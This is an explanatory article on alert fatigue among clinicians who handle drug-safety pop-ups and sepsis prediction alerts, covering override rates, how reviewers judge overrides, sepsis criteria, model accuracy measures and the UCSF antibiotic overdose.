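# Alert fatigue among clinicians who oversee clinical decision support and sepsis prediction algorithms

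## Alerts, sepsis and the clinician's part in judging warnings

Alert fatigue is a loss of attention or response to computer warnings in people who receive many of them, especially when most of the warnings are uninformative. In hospitals, the warnings come from software that checks orders and patient records. It may warn a doctor ordering a drug about a possible interaction, or notify a nurse opening a record that the patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. A clinician (a doctor, nurse, pharmacist or other professional who looks after patients) then has to judge whether the warning fits the patient, and the system's safety depends on that judgement. But clinicians override most alerts, and the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, the most widely studied sepsis algorithm, performed poorly when outside researchers tested it. Clinicians who stop reading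 warnings can miss an important one, and those who act on every warning will give antibiotics to people who have no infection.

The warnings usually appear in the electronic health record (EHR), the computer system in which a hospital or practice keeps patient records and orders drugs and tests. Clinical decision support is software, usually inside the EHR, that gives clinicians patient-specific warnings, reminders or advice. According to *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020), such systems date back to the 1970s, but the early ones were slow, connected poorly with other hospital systems and were rarely used outside academic settings. Alerts are only one form of decision support. Others, such as dashboards, documentation templates and order sets (ready-made bundles of orders for a common condition), appear only when a clinician opens them.

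### One alert, from rule to answer

Sutton and colleagues divide a decision support system into three parts. The base holds the rules or algorithm and the available data, the inference engine applies them to a particular patient, and the communication mechanism is the screen where the result appears. An allergy warning uses all three. For *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, Khan and Schnipper (2026) interviewed staff at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One clinician described patients whose records list opioids, a class of strong painkillers, as an allergy because the drugs once made them itch. Itching is a side effect of opioids and usually not an allergy.

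An opioid allergy alert follows an IF-THEN rule: if the new order contains an opioid and the allergy list contains an opioid, show the warning. When a doctor orders morphine and the inference engine finds a match, a pop-up opens before the order goes through. The doctor can accept the advice by cancelling the order or choosing another drug, or override it by dismissing the alert or continuing against its advice. Many systems then ask for a reason, from a menu or in free text. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), a review of 23 studies, lists common reasons, including "will monitor", "patient tolerated before" and "no reasonable alternatives". If an alert requires no response, the doctor can ignore it.

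Overriding the alert is correct here, and an expert who later reviewed the chart would class the override as appropriate. The rule worked as designed, but the allergy list is wrong. Because the override does not correct the list, the same alert will appear at the next opioid order.

This pop-up is an interruptive alert, which stops the clinician's work until she answers it. A passive alert, such as an icon or a flag, appears without stopping anything. The same advice can take either form. Blecker, Pandya and colleagues (2019), in *Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support*, built two versions of a recommendation to prescribe a standard heart drug to inpatients with heart failure, one a pop-up at the moment of ordering and the other an entry in the sidebar of the screen. Clinicians can miss a passive alert, while a pop-up can open at a bad moment. The system described in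 *An Accessible Clinical Decision Support System to Curtail Anesthetic Greenhouse Gases* gave anaesthetists at the University of California, San Francisco, a coloured notice at the side of the screen because its designers worried that a pop-up might open during an emergency in the operating room.

*Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2026) uses a four-stage model from psychology: the clinician notices the alert, recognises what it is, works out whether it matters for this patient, and chooses a response. Attention can fail at any stage, but the EHR records only the response. A doctor who considers an opioid warning for a minute before overriding it leaves the same log entry as one who closes it unread, so a count of overrides is at best an indirect measure of fatigue.

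People also make decisions about an alert long before it reaches a screen. At the Brigham, clinical leads review requests for new alerts, specialty committees decide on them, and an information systems team builds and maintains them. The team usually runs a new alert in silent mode for a few weeks to a month, to see how often it would fire before anyone is shown it.

### Kinds of warning

Research on alert fatigue covers several kinds of warning, which differ in what triggers them and how clinicians can respond.

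- Drug alerts appear while a clinician orders a medicine. They cover recorded allergies, interactions between two drugs, doses outside the usual range, duplicate prescriptions, and drugs that suit a patient's age, kidney function or pregnancy badly.
- Care reminders concern something that nobody has yet done, such as a flu vaccination, treatment to prevent blood clots or a resuscitation plan. Hospital staff often call them best practice advisories, or BPAs, though the same label covers many other pop-ups.
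- Sepsis and deterioration alerts flag patients who may be getting worse. They rest on a pattern of vital signs and test results, so the chart rarely holds one fact that would settle whether the alert is right.
- Inbox notifications collect in a clinician's message folder in the EHR: test results, questions from patients, requests for repeat prescriptions. They seldom interrupt, but somebody has to open and clear them.
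- Bedside device alarms are the sounds and lights of heart monitors, ventilators and infusion pumps. Most come from the device itself rather than from the EHR.

According to *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, the term "alert fatigue" derives from "alarm fatigue", which researchers observed in aviation and the nuclear industry, where false alarms were frequent. Clinicians use the two terms interchangeably; one whom Khan and Schnipper interviewed spoke of alarm fatigue from pop-ups. The distinction still matters when interpreting the evidence. Overriding a drug alert has a fairly clear meaning, because the clinician went ahead with the order, but a doctor who dismisses a sepsis pop-up may have rejected the warning or may already have sent off the blood tests.

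### Sepsis

Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction that occurs when the body's response to an infection injures its own tissues. Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues (2026), in *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, the main international treatment guideline, estimate about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year. *Machine learning for predicting mortality in patients with sepsis*, a systematic review, cites a much higher estimate of 21.4 million deaths for 2021. Singer, Deutschman and colleagues (2016), in *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)*, report that roughly 10% of patients with suspected infection and modest organ dysfunction die in hospital, compared with 8.1% for a major type of heart attack. In septic shock, where circulation and cell metabolism also fail, the rate exceeds 40%.

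Delay matters because infection and organ failure can both progress within hours. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) recommend giving antimicrobial drugs immediately, ideally within an hour of recognition, to patients with possible, probable or definite septic shock and to patients without shock whose sepsis is probable or definite. If sepsis is only possible and there is no shock, the guideline panel suggests a rapid investigation first, with drugs within three hours if the concern persists. If infection is unlikely and there is no shock, it suggests withholding the drugs and watching the patient closely. A clinician who receives a sepsis alert therefore has to judge quickly how likely sepsis is, under time limits whose supporting evidence the panel grades as very low in certainty.

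Sepsis is a syndrome, a cluster of signs with many possible causes, and Singer and colleagues state that it has no gold-standard test. Cultures, which grow microbes from blood or other fluids, are positive in only 30% to 40% of cases. Organ dysfunction can also come from injury, other illness or treatment. The Society of Critical Care Medicine therefore calls sepsis a clinical diagnosis that no single biomarker or test should rule in or out.

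### The criteria that label a case

Researchers and software designers nevertheless need a yes or a no, and they get it from checklists.

| Criteria | What they count | When they are met |
|---|---|---|
| SIRS (systemic inflammatory response syndrome), 1991 | Temperature above 38°C or below 36°C; heart rate above 90 a minute; breathing rate above 20 a minute or low carbon dioxide in the blood; abnormal white blood cell count | Two or more of the four |
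| SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) | Lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, nervous system and kidneys, each graded 0 to 4 | A rise of 2 points or more signals organ dysfunction |
| qSOFA ("quick SOFA"), 2016 | Breathing rate of 22 a minute or more; systolic blood pressure of 100 mm Hg or less; altered mental state | Two or more of the three |
| Sepsis-3, 2016 | Suspected or documented infection, together with SOFA | Infection plus a SOFA rise of 2 points or more |

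From 1991 until 2016, the standard definition of sepsis was infection plus SIRS, a set of signs of inflammation. Singer and colleagues abandoned that definition because many hospital patients meet the SIRS criteria without ever having an infection, while one in eight intensive care patients in Australia and New Zealand with infection and new organ failure did not meet them. The new definition, Sepsis-3, is based on organ dysfunction, measured by the SOFA score, instead of inflammation. Because SOFA needs laboratory results, they added qSOFA as a bedside prompt, and they stressed that neither score defines sepsis on its own.

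SIRS is still used for screening, however. SCCM now recommends SIRS or one of the early warning scores that hospitals compute from vital signs (NEWS, NEWS2 or MEWS) over qSOFA for identifying patients who need a closer look. SOFA was also updated recently. *Validation of SOFA-2 score in sepsis and exploration of its extension* describes new cut-offs that give some patients higher or lower scores than before. The German *S3 guideline on sepsis* notes that many of the studies behind current advice selected patients using criteria that are now out of date.

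Two studies can even use the same name for different labels. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs Sepsis-3 from the EHR. It treats a body fluid culture and at least two doses of antibiotics, close together in time, as evidence of suspected infection, and requires a SOFA change of 2 points or more between 48 hours before and 24 hours after the suspected infection. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, also reports a Sepsis-3 label but requires a 2-point rise in qSOFA. If a patient is on antibiotics for a suspected infection and their creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, climbs from 1.0 to 2.5 mg/dL while blood pressure, breathing and alertness stay normal, they gain 2 SOFA points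 and no qSOFA points. The first study would count this as sepsis and the second would not, so the same alert would be correct in one and false in the other.

Both labels also depend on clinicians having ordered cultures and antibiotics, so they miss septic patients whom nobody suspected or treated. An alert would be most useful for those patients. Some studies instead use the diagnosis codes that hospitals enter for billing, but Singer and colleagues regard inconsistent coding as a problem too.

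### Fixed rules and models that keep scoring

The simplest sepsis alert is a fixed rule, such as notifying the nurse when a patient meets two SIRS criteria. Anyone can read the rule, and a clinician who receives the alert can see which measurements triggered it.

Developers build a sepsis prediction model from a large set of past hospital records in which they have labelled the patients who developed sepsis. They use these records to fit a formula that turns measurements into a risk score. The Epic Sepsis Model comes from Epic Systems, a company that sells EHR software. Version 1, from 2018, uses a form of logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements. Version 2, from 2022, combines many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the trees before it. Sutton and colleagues wrote in 2020 that decision support based on machine learning was not yet widely used. Wong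 and colleagues report that, by Epic's count, 731 hospitals were running version 2 by August 2025.

The model scores every patient in the emergency department or on a ward from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day. A higher score means a higher risk of sepsis, but the score is not a percentage chance. Each hospital chooses a threshold, and the system raises an alert when a score reaches or exceeds it. Epic suggested 25 as a starting point for evaluating version 2. A patient whose score hovers around the threshold could set off repeated alerts, so hospitals may silence further alerts on that patient for a set time, such as eight hours. The clinician sees that the score has reached the threshold, but the reason is harder to trace than with a rule-based alert, because version 2 uses 66 features of the patient's record.

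### Accuracy in words

A hypothetical example illustrates the measures researchers use to judge such a model. Suppose 1,000 patients pass through a hospital, 40 of them develop sepsis, and the model raises an alert on 120 patients.

| | Develop sepsis | Do not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 24 | 96 | 120 |
| No alert | 16 | 864 | 880 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, here 24 of 40, or 60%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag, here 864 of 960, or 90%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are correct, here 24 of 120, or 20%. The number needed to evaluate (NNE) is how many alerts a clinician must check, on average, to find one true case, and it equals 1 divided by PPV, or 5 here. Four alerts in five are false despite the 90% specificity, because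 patients without sepsis outnumber patients with it by 24 to 1.

Now suppose the hospital lowers the threshold to miss fewer cases. The model flags 32 of the 40 septic patients, and also 288 of the other 960. Sensitivity rises to 80%, specificity falls to 70%, and PPV halves to 10%. The model finds eight more cases but sends 200 more alerts. Every threshold involves this trade-off, so choosing one means deciding how many false alarms to accept for each case found.

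The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so it doesn't depend on an alert threshold. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The example has 40 patients with sepsis and 960 without, which makes 38,400 possible pairs of one septic and one non-septic patient. An AUROC of 0.85 would mean that the septic patient has the higher score in 32,640 of them. Because each pair contains one patient of each kind, the AUROC doesn't reflect how rare sepsis is, and a model with a high AUROC can still produce mostly false alerts.

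The example is an encounter-level evaluation, which judges the model once per hospital stay even though the model scores each patient many times. A prediction-level evaluation judges each score separately, so the researcher must decide how soon sepsis has to follow a high score for that score to count as correct. Wong and colleagues use limits of 4 hours, 12 hours and the whole stay. If a patient's score first crosses the threshold three days before sepsis begins, it counts as a correct alert in their encounter-level analysis but a false one in their 4-hour analysis.

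## How often clinicians override alerts, and how often they are right

Clinicians override roughly four out of five drug interaction alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and found a pooled override rate of 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%), with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. This preprint has not been peer reviewed, but its estimate falls well within the 49% to 96% range that writers on alert fatigue have quoted for two decades. That range comes from a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, which *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) cites for interaction alerts in particular.

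Estimates of how often overrides are right vary widely. In the 23 studies that Poly and colleagues collected, average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%, and reviewers judged 29.4% to 100% of the overrides appropriate. O'Sullivan and colleagues found a similarly wide range for interaction alerts alone, with from 3.2% to more than 90% of overrides inappropriate.

Some of the spread comes from mixing different kinds of alert. The table gives the lowest and highest figures among the studies that Poly and colleagues list. (The ranges in their abstract differ slightly for some types.)

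| Type of drug alert | Override rate | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded allergy | 46–91% | 83–100% |
| Duplicate prescription | 29–96% | 82–98% |
| Drug outside the preferred list (formulary) | 61–85% | 57–83% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Interaction between two drugs | 56–96% | 0–84% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 12–88% |
| Patient's age | 2–87% | 14–57% |

Clinicians are usually right to override allergy and duplicate alerts, but often wrong to override kidney and age alerts. The kidney figures vary too much for a single typical value to be useful. The 0% for interaction alerts comes from an intensive care study of an unusual group of overrides, those that clinicians had explained as an "inaccurate warning".

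Override rates do not appear to be falling. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, a systematic review, cites a study of two large academic centres in which the override rate for allergy alerts rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013.

### Interaction and kidney alerts in the same clinics

The contrast between alert types is clearest in two studies that both covered the same 36 primary care practices, affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, from 2009 to 2011.

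In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) studied only alerts about drug interactions likely to cause serious injury, in a hospital network that had already pruned its list of interactions to cut false warnings. Prescribers received 24,849 of these alerts and accepted 40%. The researchers then reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates and judged 338 of the 496 (68.2%) appropriate. Of the 158 inappropriate overrides, 45 put the patient at risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure, 34 of serotonin syndrome (a dangerous reaction to too much serotonin activity in the body) and 26 of heart damage or rhythm disturbances.

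The researchers also checked the charts to see whether prescribers had done what they said they would. Prescribers gave "will monitor as recommended" as the reason for 121 of the appropriate overrides, but someone ordered the test in time for only 43 of those. The researchers found the promised action, or evidence for the stated reason, in 214 of the 338 appropriate overrides. Those 214 were 43% of the 496 overrides sampled.

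In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, Cho, Slight and colleagues (2014) found that prescribers overrode 3,221 of 4,120 kidney alerts (78.2%). Reviewers judged only 85 of 289 sampled overrides (29.4%) appropriate. In most of those 85, the patient's kidney function was temporarily reduced or right at the drug's cut-off. The most common reason prescribers gave was "Patient has tolerated this drug in the past", which the chart supported in about a third of cases. Overrides on repeat prescriptions were appropriate 36% of the time, compared with under 5% for new ones.

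Slight and colleagues sampled only heavy overriders, so their 68.2% may not apply to other clinicians. The kidney study by Cho and colleagues eases this concern somewhat, because it sampled heavy and light overriders separately and found similar shares of appropriate overrides, 28.4% and 31.6%.

### How reviewers decide that an override was right

To judge whether overrides were appropriate, a team of physicians, pharmacists and sometimes nurses first writes criteria based on guidelines, earlier studies and their own experience. Reviewers then apply the criteria to the patient's chart for each sampled override and settle disagreements by discussion or by asking a third person. Most studies report the reviewers' agreement as kappa, a statistic that is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, kappa ranged from 0.79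 to 0.97.

High agreement shows that two people applied the same criteria consistently, but another team might have written different criteria. Slight and colleagues looked first at the drug pair and classed the override as inappropriate if the pair carried one of a list of serious risks. Cho and colleagues looked first at the patient, checking six months of kidney results, then notes and history, then whether the prescriber had tried a substitute. If a patient has safely taken a risky pair for years, the two teams could easily class the override differently.

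A comparison of two studies suggests how much the reviewers' criteria matter. Karen Nanji, an author of both Harvard studies, also led a study of outpatient drug alerts over the same three years. According to HealthExec's *Study*, a trade press summary, it covered 157,483 alerts, of which prescribers overrode 82,889, about half of them appropriately. Poly and colleagues give its results by type. For interaction alerts, Nanji's team found an override rate of 60.2%, almost the same as Slight and colleagues, but classed 12% of overrides as appropriate, compared with 68.2% in Slight's study. For kidney alerts, the override rates were 78.0% and 78.2%, and the appropriate shares were 12% and 29.4%. The samples differed as well as the criteria. Still, it seems very unlikely that overrides of interaction alerts were appropriate more than five times as often in one study as in the other, so most of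 the gap probably comes from how the reviewers judged them.

The choice of sample can also change the share of overrides judged appropriate. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined two hospitals in Riyadh where clinicians overrode 95.2% of more than 4.4 million alerts in two and a half years. Inpatient prescribing produced 323 alerts for every 100 drug orders. Nearly 80% of all the alerts were for duplicate drugs, and some of these resulted from the way drugs had to be ordered. A doctor who wanted 9 mg of warfarin, a blood thinner, had to combine several tablet strengths, and each extra strength could count as a duplicate. Two pharmacists judged 244 of 307 sampled overrides (79.5%) appropriate. But duplicates made up only 37 of the 307, so rare alert types counted for far more in the sample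 than in the hospitals. Weighting each type by its true number of overrides raises the appropriate share to about 87%.

Override rates also depend on how repeat alerts are counted. At Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan, Nasuhara and colleagues started with 1,449 alerts about forbidden drug combinations. Many were repeats, because doctors who cancelled an order often re-entered it minutes later. Merging repeats from the same day left 531 alerts, and merging those for the same patient, doctor and drug pair over the year left 170. The published override rate of 65.3% is based on the 170, though using the 531 would also have been reasonable.

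Hospitals can also differ in which types of alert clinicians handle most appropriately. In Riyadh, allergy overrides were the least often appropriate, at 62% for alerts about recorded allergies and 43% for a separate "new drug allergy" alert, whereas in the studies in the table above, at least 83% of allergy overrides were appropriate. *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts* reports that staff at a hospital in Jeddah, also in Saudi Arabia, were more likely to respond appropriately to allergy alerts than to any other kind. A hospital that wants to know which alerts its clinicians wrongly dismiss will therefore probably have to review its own charts.

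### What an override rate cannot separate

A high override rate could mean that the alerts are poor or that clinicians have stopped paying attention. To distinguish between these explanations, some studies also review whether the overrides were appropriate, but this only partly works.

A doctor who closes every alert unread can have a higher share of overrides judged appropriate than one who reads them all. If a system raises 100 alerts and only 8 deserve action, a doctor who closes all 100 unread has an override rate of 100%, and reviewers would class 92% of her overrides as appropriate. If another hospital has a much better system, in which 50 of every 100 alerts deserve action, a doctor there might read each one, act on 40 of the 50 and override the other 60. Reviewers would class 50 of his 60 overrides, or 83%, as appropriate.

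The missing number is the share of worthwhile alerts that the clinician acted on, which is 0 of 8 for her and 40 of 50 for him. Calculating it requires reviewing accepted alerts as well as overridden ones, but the Harvard and Riyadh teams sampled only overrides. The high share of appropriate overrides in Riyadh could therefore come from careful doctors, or from doctors who dismissed nearly everything by reflex and were usually lucky. Alsaidan and colleagues also found that 246 of the 307 alerts had appeared exactly as the rules intended. Since 244 of the overrides were appropriate, at least 183 alerts, or 60% of the sample, must have been both correct by the rule and right to dismiss. This suggests that the rules are too broad, whether or not the doctors were careful.

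The override reasons recorded in Riyadh mostly don't show whether clinicians had thought about the alert. Clinicians gave no reason for 37.7% of overrides, and for another 43.4% they picked "physician approved override", which explains nothing. They typed their own reason 13,461 times, but 68% of those entries were nonsense, such as a single repeated letter. Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, counted 7,098 interaction alerts among inpatients at a 326-bed hospital in Medina in 2020. Physicians overrode 6,551 of them (92%), and in a third of cases the reason they gave was that they would monitor the patient as recommended. That reason is more informative, but the researchers did not check whether monitoring followed, and the Harvard charts suggest it often would not have.

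Some overrides postpone a decision rather than reject the alert. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) reports that primary care doctors overrode an alert about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease 742 of the 1,243 times it appeared. In 650 of those overrides, the doctor chose "will repeat the blood pressure measurement", "will review chart" or "will discuss with patient". These are reasonable steps to take before changing a prescription, if the doctor follows through, but they are still logged as overrides.

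Other overrides depend on the patient's history. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers warnings about anti-inflammatory painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break such drugs down. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37%. The rate was 4% in emergency departments and 57% in rheumatology, where many patients take these painkillers for years. Almost all the overrides (845 of 882) involved patients who had received such a drug before. For patients who had not, clinicians overrode 37 of 949 alerts, about 4%. This difference suggests that clinicians were not dismissing alerts indiscriminately out of fatigue. The overrides may still have been wrong, because having taken a drug before does not remove the genetic risk.

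Some overridden alerts are faulty. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes a prompt to check an inpatient's home medicines that also appeared when outpatient clinicians opened the record, though they could do nothing except close it. Clinicians also dismiss useful alerts. *Evaluating EHR-Integrated Digital Technologies for Medication-Related Outcomes and Health Equity*, a scoping review, describes a system that raised alerts on only 0.4% of medication orders. Assessors found 80% of its alerts clinically useful, but they led to a changed order only 43% of the time.

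Override rates also depend on how forceful the alert is, which makes hospitals even harder to compare. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes one specialty hospital's system for checking prescriptions, in which mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders stopped 1%.

Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, question whether the literature has measured alert fatigue at all. Of the 22 systematic reviews they examined, only one gave a working definition, and it used the number of alerts as a proxy. Only three reported how many overrides were inappropriate. They argue that real fatigue should weaken responses to every type of alert about equally. If clinicians override some types far more than others, as in Nanji's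 outpatient data, they may be misjudging the danger of particular alerts, or those alerts may be badly designed. In that case, stating the danger more clearly might help more than reducing the number of alerts, and removing alerts could even do harm.

They propose measuring alert fatigue as a lasting fall in the rate of appropriate responses, compared with an earlier baseline in the same setting and after accounting for other causes such as workload. They admit that nobody has tested this measure. Hospitals would have to judge repeatedly whether responses were appropriate, which is expensive, and the measure would miss clinicians who arrived already fatigued from another hospital with the same software.

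### Harm after inappropriate overrides

Far fewer studies follow patients to see what happened next. Of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, only five reported clinical outcomes.

The most detailed figures come from intensive care, in work by Adrian Wong and colleagues (not the Wong who tested the second Epic model) that Poly and colleagues summarise. In a prospective study from 2016 and 2017, the team judged whether each override was appropriate, then looked for adverse drug events, meaning harm from a drug, and potential events, where harm could have followed. They counted 16.5 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. The gap varied by type of alert.

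| Type of alert | Events per 100 inappropriate overrides | Events per 100 appropriate overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney function | 30.8 | 0 |
| Dose | 17.6 | 11.1 |
| Recorded allergy | 11.5 | 0.6 |
| Interaction | 11.4 | 2.0 |
| Patient's age | 11.1 | 0 |

In the team's statistical model, an inappropriate override was associated with about six times the odds of an event and with an intensive care stay 2.25 days longer. A separate study of dose alerts by Wong's group found 5.0 adverse events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 1.3 per 100 appropriate ones.

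The overrides probably caused some of these outcomes, but the study design cannot show how much. Very sick patients need risky drug combinations more often, suffer more adverse events and stay longer, however clinicians respond to alerts. A longer stay also gives more time for alerts to appear. Reviewers who have the whole chart may see the outcome, which could bias their judgment of the override. Among dose alerts, even overrides that reviewers approved were followed by adverse events 11 times in 100.

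Poly and colleagues describe a patient with a recorded reaction to vancomycin, an antibiotic that can cause flushing and a rash. The prescriber overrode the allergy alert, reasoning that the patient had tolerated the drug before, and the patient developed a rash.

At the Hokkaido hospital, doctors had to phone a pharmacist for a password that changed every day before they could override an alert, so nobody could do it absent-mindedly. They still overrode 111 of the 170 alerts. Nasuhara and colleagues searched the records up to 28 months later and found no incident linked to any of those drug combinations. This is mildly reassuring about deliberate overrides, although zero events in 111 cases would not be surprising even if the true rate were 2% or 3%. The search could also find only interactions that someone had noticed and recorded.

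Drug alerts can be useful despite high override rates. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review of patient safety practices, found moderately strong evidence that ordering systems with drug alerts reduce medication errors and weaker evidence that they prevent adverse drug events. A system can be worth having even if clinicians heed only a small share of its alerts, as long as that share includes the alerts about dangerous orders.

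### The antibiotic overdose at UCSF

In July 2013 a 16-year-old patient at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) swallowed 38½ antibiotic tablets when he should have taken one. Robert Wachter, a physician there, reconstructs the case in *The Digital Doctor* (2015).

The boy had a rare genetic disease and took the antibiotic, a combination of trimethoprim and sulfamethoxazole, to prevent infections. His usual dose was one tablet containing 160 mg of trimethoprim, twice a day. Because he weighed less than 40 kg, hospital policy required the doctor in training who admitted him to order by weight. At 5 mg per kilogram, the dose for his weight of 38.6 kg was 193 mg, which did not match any tablet. A pharmacist noticed and asked her to re-enter the order as 160 mg. She typed 160, but the field was still set to milligrams per kilogram, so the software multiplied 160 by 38.6 and produced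 an order for more than 6,000 mg.

The software then warned her that the dose was too high, and she dismissed the alert. When the order came back to the pharmacist, he also got a warning and dismissed it. A robot packed the tablets. The nurse on the ward thought the number of tablets was strange, but the bar-code scanner showed that they matched the order, so she gave them to the boy. Hours later he had a major seizure, but he survived.

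Wachter reports that UCSF pharmacists received pop-ups on nearly half of about 350,000 medication orders a month, and that the warning about this dose looked much like the warnings about trivial problems. A pharmacist who dismissed nearly all of those pop-ups could still have scored well in an appropriateness review, because most of them were unimportant. In this case the alert was correct, but two trained people overrode it before the drug left the pharmacy. The bar-code scan could not catch the mistake because it compares the tablets with the order, which was already wrong.

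## Why clinicians stop responding

The doctor and the pharmacist at UCSF both dismissed a correct warning, and there are at least three possible explanations. They may have had too much to sort through at once. They may have seen so many similar pop-ups that they hardly noticed this one. Or they may have learned from experience that pop-ups like it were almost always wrong. These explanations lead to different predictions about when clinicians stop responding, and each calls for a different remedy.

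### Overload, desensitisation and learned distrust

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two of these mechanisms. In cognitive overload, a clinician receives more information than she has the time or attention to sort into relevant and irrelevant. She should respond less when more alerts arrive together or her patients are more complicated, and recover when the load drops. In desensitisation, repeated exposure to an alert wears down the response to it. Clinicians should then respond most to a new alert soon after its launch and less over time, even if their load stays the same, and a new design might restore their response.

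The idea of learned distrust comes from human factors research, which studies how people work with machines. According to this idea, clinicians keep track, consciously or not, of how often an alert has been right, and respond to it about that often. If so, their response rate should depend on the alert's accuracy, and a day with few alerts or a new design would not raise the rate for long.

Psychologists use the term probability matching for responding to alarms about as often as they are true. In *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), 138 undergraduates worked on a demanding task while hearing alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms. The rest responded to all the alarms or to none.

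Matching, or responding to alerts at the rate they prove true, is a poor strategy when people can't tell true alarms from false ones. If an alert is right 10% of the time and a clinician responds to 10 out of every 100, picked roughly at random, she catches on average one of the ten real problems. She should check all 100 if a missed problem is much worse than a wasted check. Otherwise she should check none, and the hospital should turn the alert off. People often match anyway. According to *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* (2016), many people who matched when real money was at stake rated the alternative strategy as better once someone described it to them. The paper describes matching as an intuitive habit that deliberate thought can override but often doesn't.

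Clinicians usually know more than the students did because they can look at the patient. They can often dismiss a wrong allergy alert at a glance, so matching probably better describes how they treat alerts that are hard to check, such as sepsis scores. The stakes also matter. One clinician whom Khan and Schnipper interviewed in Boston found false positives tolerable for more serious problems.

### Reminders in New York health centres

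Ancker and colleagues tested overload and desensitisation as explanations using records from the Institute for Family Health, a network of safety-net clinics in and around New York City. From January 2010 to June 2013, 112 primary care clinicians (93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners) received 1,266,325 reminders about recommended care and 326,203 drug alerts about interactions or allergies during 430,803 visits. A typical clinician got more than 4,000 reminders and about 1,000 drug alerts a year, and accepted roughly a fifth of the reminders but less than 1% of the drug alerts.

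The researchers had to devise their own measures of overload, because no validated ones existed for this kind of data. They used patients and visits per year for the amount of work, and alerts per visit and the patients' other illnesses for its complexity. They could not review more than a million alerts by hand to see which were useful. Instead they counted repeats, meaning alerts that the same clinician had already received for the same patient that year, on the grounds that earlier studies had found repeats less informative. For the median clinician, repeats made up 26.2% of reminders and 31.8% of drug alerts. (The paper's abstract gives these shares the wrong way round.)

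The table shows how the acceptance of reminders differed between clinicians, after adjusting for the other factors.

| Difference between clinicians | Difference in reminder acceptance rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One more reminder per visit | 30% lower | 18% to 40% lower |
| Share of repeats five percentage points higher | 10% lower | 5% to 14% lower |
| One more type of illness per patient, on average | 51% lower | 77% lower to 3% higher |
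| 100 more visits a year | 1% higher | 0% to 2% higher |
| One more drug alert per visit | 91% higher | 39% to 164% higher |

These are relative changes, so a 30% drop takes an acceptance rate of 20% down to 14%. The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit and, at a 20% acceptance rate, would accept about 0.64 of them. A clinician with 4.2 reminders per visit and a 14% rate would accept about 0.59, so the extra reminder would produce no extra action. This could happen because clinicians had time for less than one reminder per visit, however many appeared, or because most of the extra reminders didn't need action.

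The last row of the table doesn't fit the overload theory, which predicts that more drug alerts would lower the acceptance of reminders. Ancker and colleagues suggest that an unmeasured factor, such as patients taking many medicines, may explain it. That's plausible, but if differences between patients can nearly double acceptance in one row, they could also explain some of the 30% drop in another.

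The study compares clinicians' averages, so it can't show that a given clinician accepts fewer reminders on visits with more of them. Its finding that workload had no effect is also weaker than it sounds, because visits per year probably reflect how many days a clinician worked at these clinics more than how rushed she was on any of them. The researchers had no data on time pressure or interruptions. They also didn't check whether the overrides were appropriate, so some of the lower acceptance may be good judgement.

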